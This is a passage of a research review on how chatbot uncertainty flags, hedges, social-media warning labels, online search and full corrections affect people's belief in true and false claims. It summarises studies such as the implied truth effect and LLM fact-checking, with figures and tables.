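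$$\text{shift} = a\,(x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}})$$

where $x$ is the person's rating and $a$ is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who lowers a rating from 70 to 40 after the AI opposes the claim has a shift of 30 points. That person has also switched sides, which the researchers counted separately.

The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Detailed answers moved people about 4 points further than brief ones. People were not significantly more likely to switch sides after emphatic answers than after hedged ones.

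The AI was always right about the factual claims, so hedging there only kept people from moving towards the truth. On wrong answers, the same hedge would presumably help. At the rates that *Wrong with Confidence* found (24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones), hedges that each reduced movement by 5 points would reduce movement towards wrong answers by only about 0.7 points more than movement towards right ones:

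$$5 \times (0.247 - 0.111) \approx 0.7$$

In almost 10 percent of cases, people misread which side the AI supported, and those who did were far more likely to move away from its position. A flag should therefore be worded plainly, because "I could not find this trial" is harder to misread than a sentence with two qualifications and a double negative.

### Judging claims without help

Reminders would be more valuable if they taught people to spot doubtful claims that carry no flag. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested 67 people for this kind of learning over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

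Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. On the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, also fell, by 6.8 points, but that change was not statistically significant.

The study gives no sign that people learned to judge news by themselves, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot made them worse at it. No group completed the sessions without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. The drop of 15.3 points is about 0.6 of an item per person, since each session had four new items. The researchers had also removed the items that their chatbot misclassified during preparation, so participants had good reason to rely on it.

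Rani and colleagues also compared the chatbot's conversational behaviors with people's later accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with better unaided judgments afterwards but slightly worse ones during the conversation. This was one small study that examined many behaviors, but the correlations suggest testing a flag that shows users what to look for, such as a trial's registration number, against one that only gives a verdict.

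### Warning labels on social media

Much of the research on short flags concerns social media posts. Martel and Rand reviewed this research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023) and concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. MIT Sloan reports that labels lowered belief even among the quarter of people who trusted fact-checkers least and showed no sign of backfiring.

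A bare label can therefore change beliefs, but those labels had two advantages over a chatbot's flags. They appeared on most of the false posts, whereas a chatbot's detector may miss a third of the unsupported claims and flag many true ones. They also carried the authority of professional fact-checkers, while a chatbot flags its own work. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on who should issue a warning as mixed. People might take a chatbot's warnings about its own claims especially seriously, or they might dismiss them, and the social media experiments can't show which.

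Labeling a claim is more useful than labeling its source, because source labels and general warnings also make people doubt true claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that these labels made people doubt headlines even when they were true.

Repeating a headline makes it seem more accurate, which can weaken a flag because a correction usually has to repeat the claim. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found this effect in people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not in people who had first rated how truthful they were. This favours placing a flag where the user first reads the claim, so that they judge its truth immediately. *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy* found that when people later recalled fake news as real, they believed it less if it had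 originally carried a label.

### What readers infer from a missing flag

Labels can also change belief in unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw a "disputed" label on six of the false headlines. Compared with the group that saw no labels, they judged those six slightly less accurate but judged the unlabelled headlines more accurate, including the other six false ones.

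The researchers show that this can be a rational inference. In a simplified version of their argument, suppose a claim has probability $p$ of being true, and a checker catches a share $c$ of false claims and never flags a true one. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever the checker catches anything. If 90 percent of a chatbot's claims are true and the checker catches 64 percent of the false ones, as EAVer did, an unflagged claim has about a 96 percent chance of being true, so a reader is right to trust it a little more than before. But a reader who assumes the checker catches 95 percent of false claims would put the chance at 99.4 percent and estimate the risk of error at about a seventh of its actual value.

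In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues measured how willing 1,568 people were to share headlines. Adding "true" labels to some verified headlines removed the effect, because a missing label then meant that nobody had checked the headline. A chatbot could similarly mark the food sentence as supported, the trial as not found and the promise about next week as unchecked.

The reasoning should also apply to other partly checked text, including the shaded answers that Villavicencio and colleagues tested. The size of the effect may differ because half of the headlines were false and they came from many publishers, while most of a chatbot's claims are true and all come from one author.

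### Searching can make false news more believable

Telling users to look a claim up may do harm, because searching online can make people more likely to believe misinformation (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). In five experiments, the researchers asked Americans to judge recent news articles with or without searching online. The table shows how searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points. The last column subtracts one effect from the other, so it has no significance test.

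| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Change in discernment (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| New articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| The same articles three to six months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| COVID-19 articles, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| New articles, separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15 | about +4 |

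Searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles. The gap between belief in true articles and belief in false ones widened slightly when the researchers compared separate groups, but narrowed when people reconsidered an earlier answer. In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called one true corrected their answer.

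What people found when they searched probably explains this. In the fifth experiment, which recorded search results, belief in false articles rose among people who saw unreliable sites but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so other differences between these people could have contributed.

Search results depended heavily on the words people used. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One false article predicted an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without that word returned none.

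Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, and the score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Good information on COVID-19 was fairly easy to find, but a newly invented story may have no reliable coverage.

These results apply most directly to a reminder containing only the words "search online to check this". A magnesium user who pastes the sentence about the Danish trial into a search engine may find a shop's website that has copied it. A link to a trial register avoids that problem, and if the chatbot has no suitable page, it can suggest neutral search terms such as "magnesium sleep randomised trial". Aslett and colleagues did not test such links or suggested search terms.

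### Fact-checks that are unsure

An AI fact-check can also have the wrong effect when it reaches no verdict. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, another saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw none. Some participants said which headlines they believed, and the rest said which they would share.

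Human fact-checks improved belief discernment by 18.1 percentage points. With ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment was 4.5 points lower on average than in the control group, but the difference was not significant.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it labeled uncertain rose by 9.1 points. The second result is more troubling for a system that flags unverified claims.

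Of the 15 "unsure" headlines, 13 were true, so readers who took "unsure" as a mild sign of truth would usually have been right. But belief in those 13 did not rise significantly, so this can't be the whole explanation. The wording may also have contributed. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that", followed by the claim, which a quick reader could take as mild support. "I found no evidence for this" is harder to read that way. Only two headlines in this category were false, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a rule on it.

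ChatGPT 3.5 lacked the web searches that newer chatbots use, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. The findings on human fact-checks may stay relevant for longer. Those fact-checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and barely changed belief in false ones. A reminder system that marks only doubtful claims would lose that benefit, which is another reason to show that the sentence about nuts and seeds has support.

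### Flags, reasons, referrals and corrections compared

The evidence on beliefs is very uneven across the main kinds of reminder.

| Reminder | Example | Tested on beliefs in chatbot replies? | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare flag | "Low confidence" | Yes, on single answers | Small effects, on right and wrong answers alike |
| Flag with a reason | "I searched two trial registers and found no such trial" | Not directly | Facts and reasoning did most of the work in *Just the Facts* |
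| Source referral | A link to NCCIH's page on magnesium | Not separately | The effect of searching depended on the results in Aslett and colleagues' experiments |
| Full correction | "The fire service traced the fire to a heater, and here is its report" | Yes, in conversations about conspiracy theories | Falls of 10 points or more in most versions |

The two tests of bare flags found fairly similar effects. Warren and colleagues' confidence labels changed accuracy ratings by just under 4 percent of the scale, and Wu and colleagues' hedges reduced belief change by 5 points out of 100. A debunking conversation moved belief by about 13 points more than a conversation on another subject. These figures come from different people and different claims, so they allow only a rough comparison between flags and corrections.

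A flag that gives a reason should change beliefs more than a bare flag, because it gives the user evidence. This is an inference from longer conversations. Mei and colleagues tested flags with explanations on chatbot replies, but they measured how people checked statements, not what people believed afterward.

Studies of referrals have also measured outcomes other than belief. Liao and Sundar, for example, found lower trust in an assistant among people who clicked to verify its answer.

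Full corrections are the best supported by evidence, but they suit only claims that a chatbot can show to be false. The successful conversations were also about beliefs that people already held or were considering, while the magnesium user may have first heard of the Danish trial a minute ago. Wu and colleagues found that weakly held beliefs changed more, so a new belief may be easier to correct. It may also return more easily once the user has forgotten the flag. Testing that would require belief ratings several weeks later.

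When a correction is possible, it should say what is true as well as what is false. Rani and colleagues summarise research showing that false claims often continue to influence people's reasoning after a retraction, and that an alternative explanation helps to prevent this. For example, if the chatbot says only that the mayor did not order the fire, the user still doesn't know what caused it, so the chatbot should add that it was a faulty heater.
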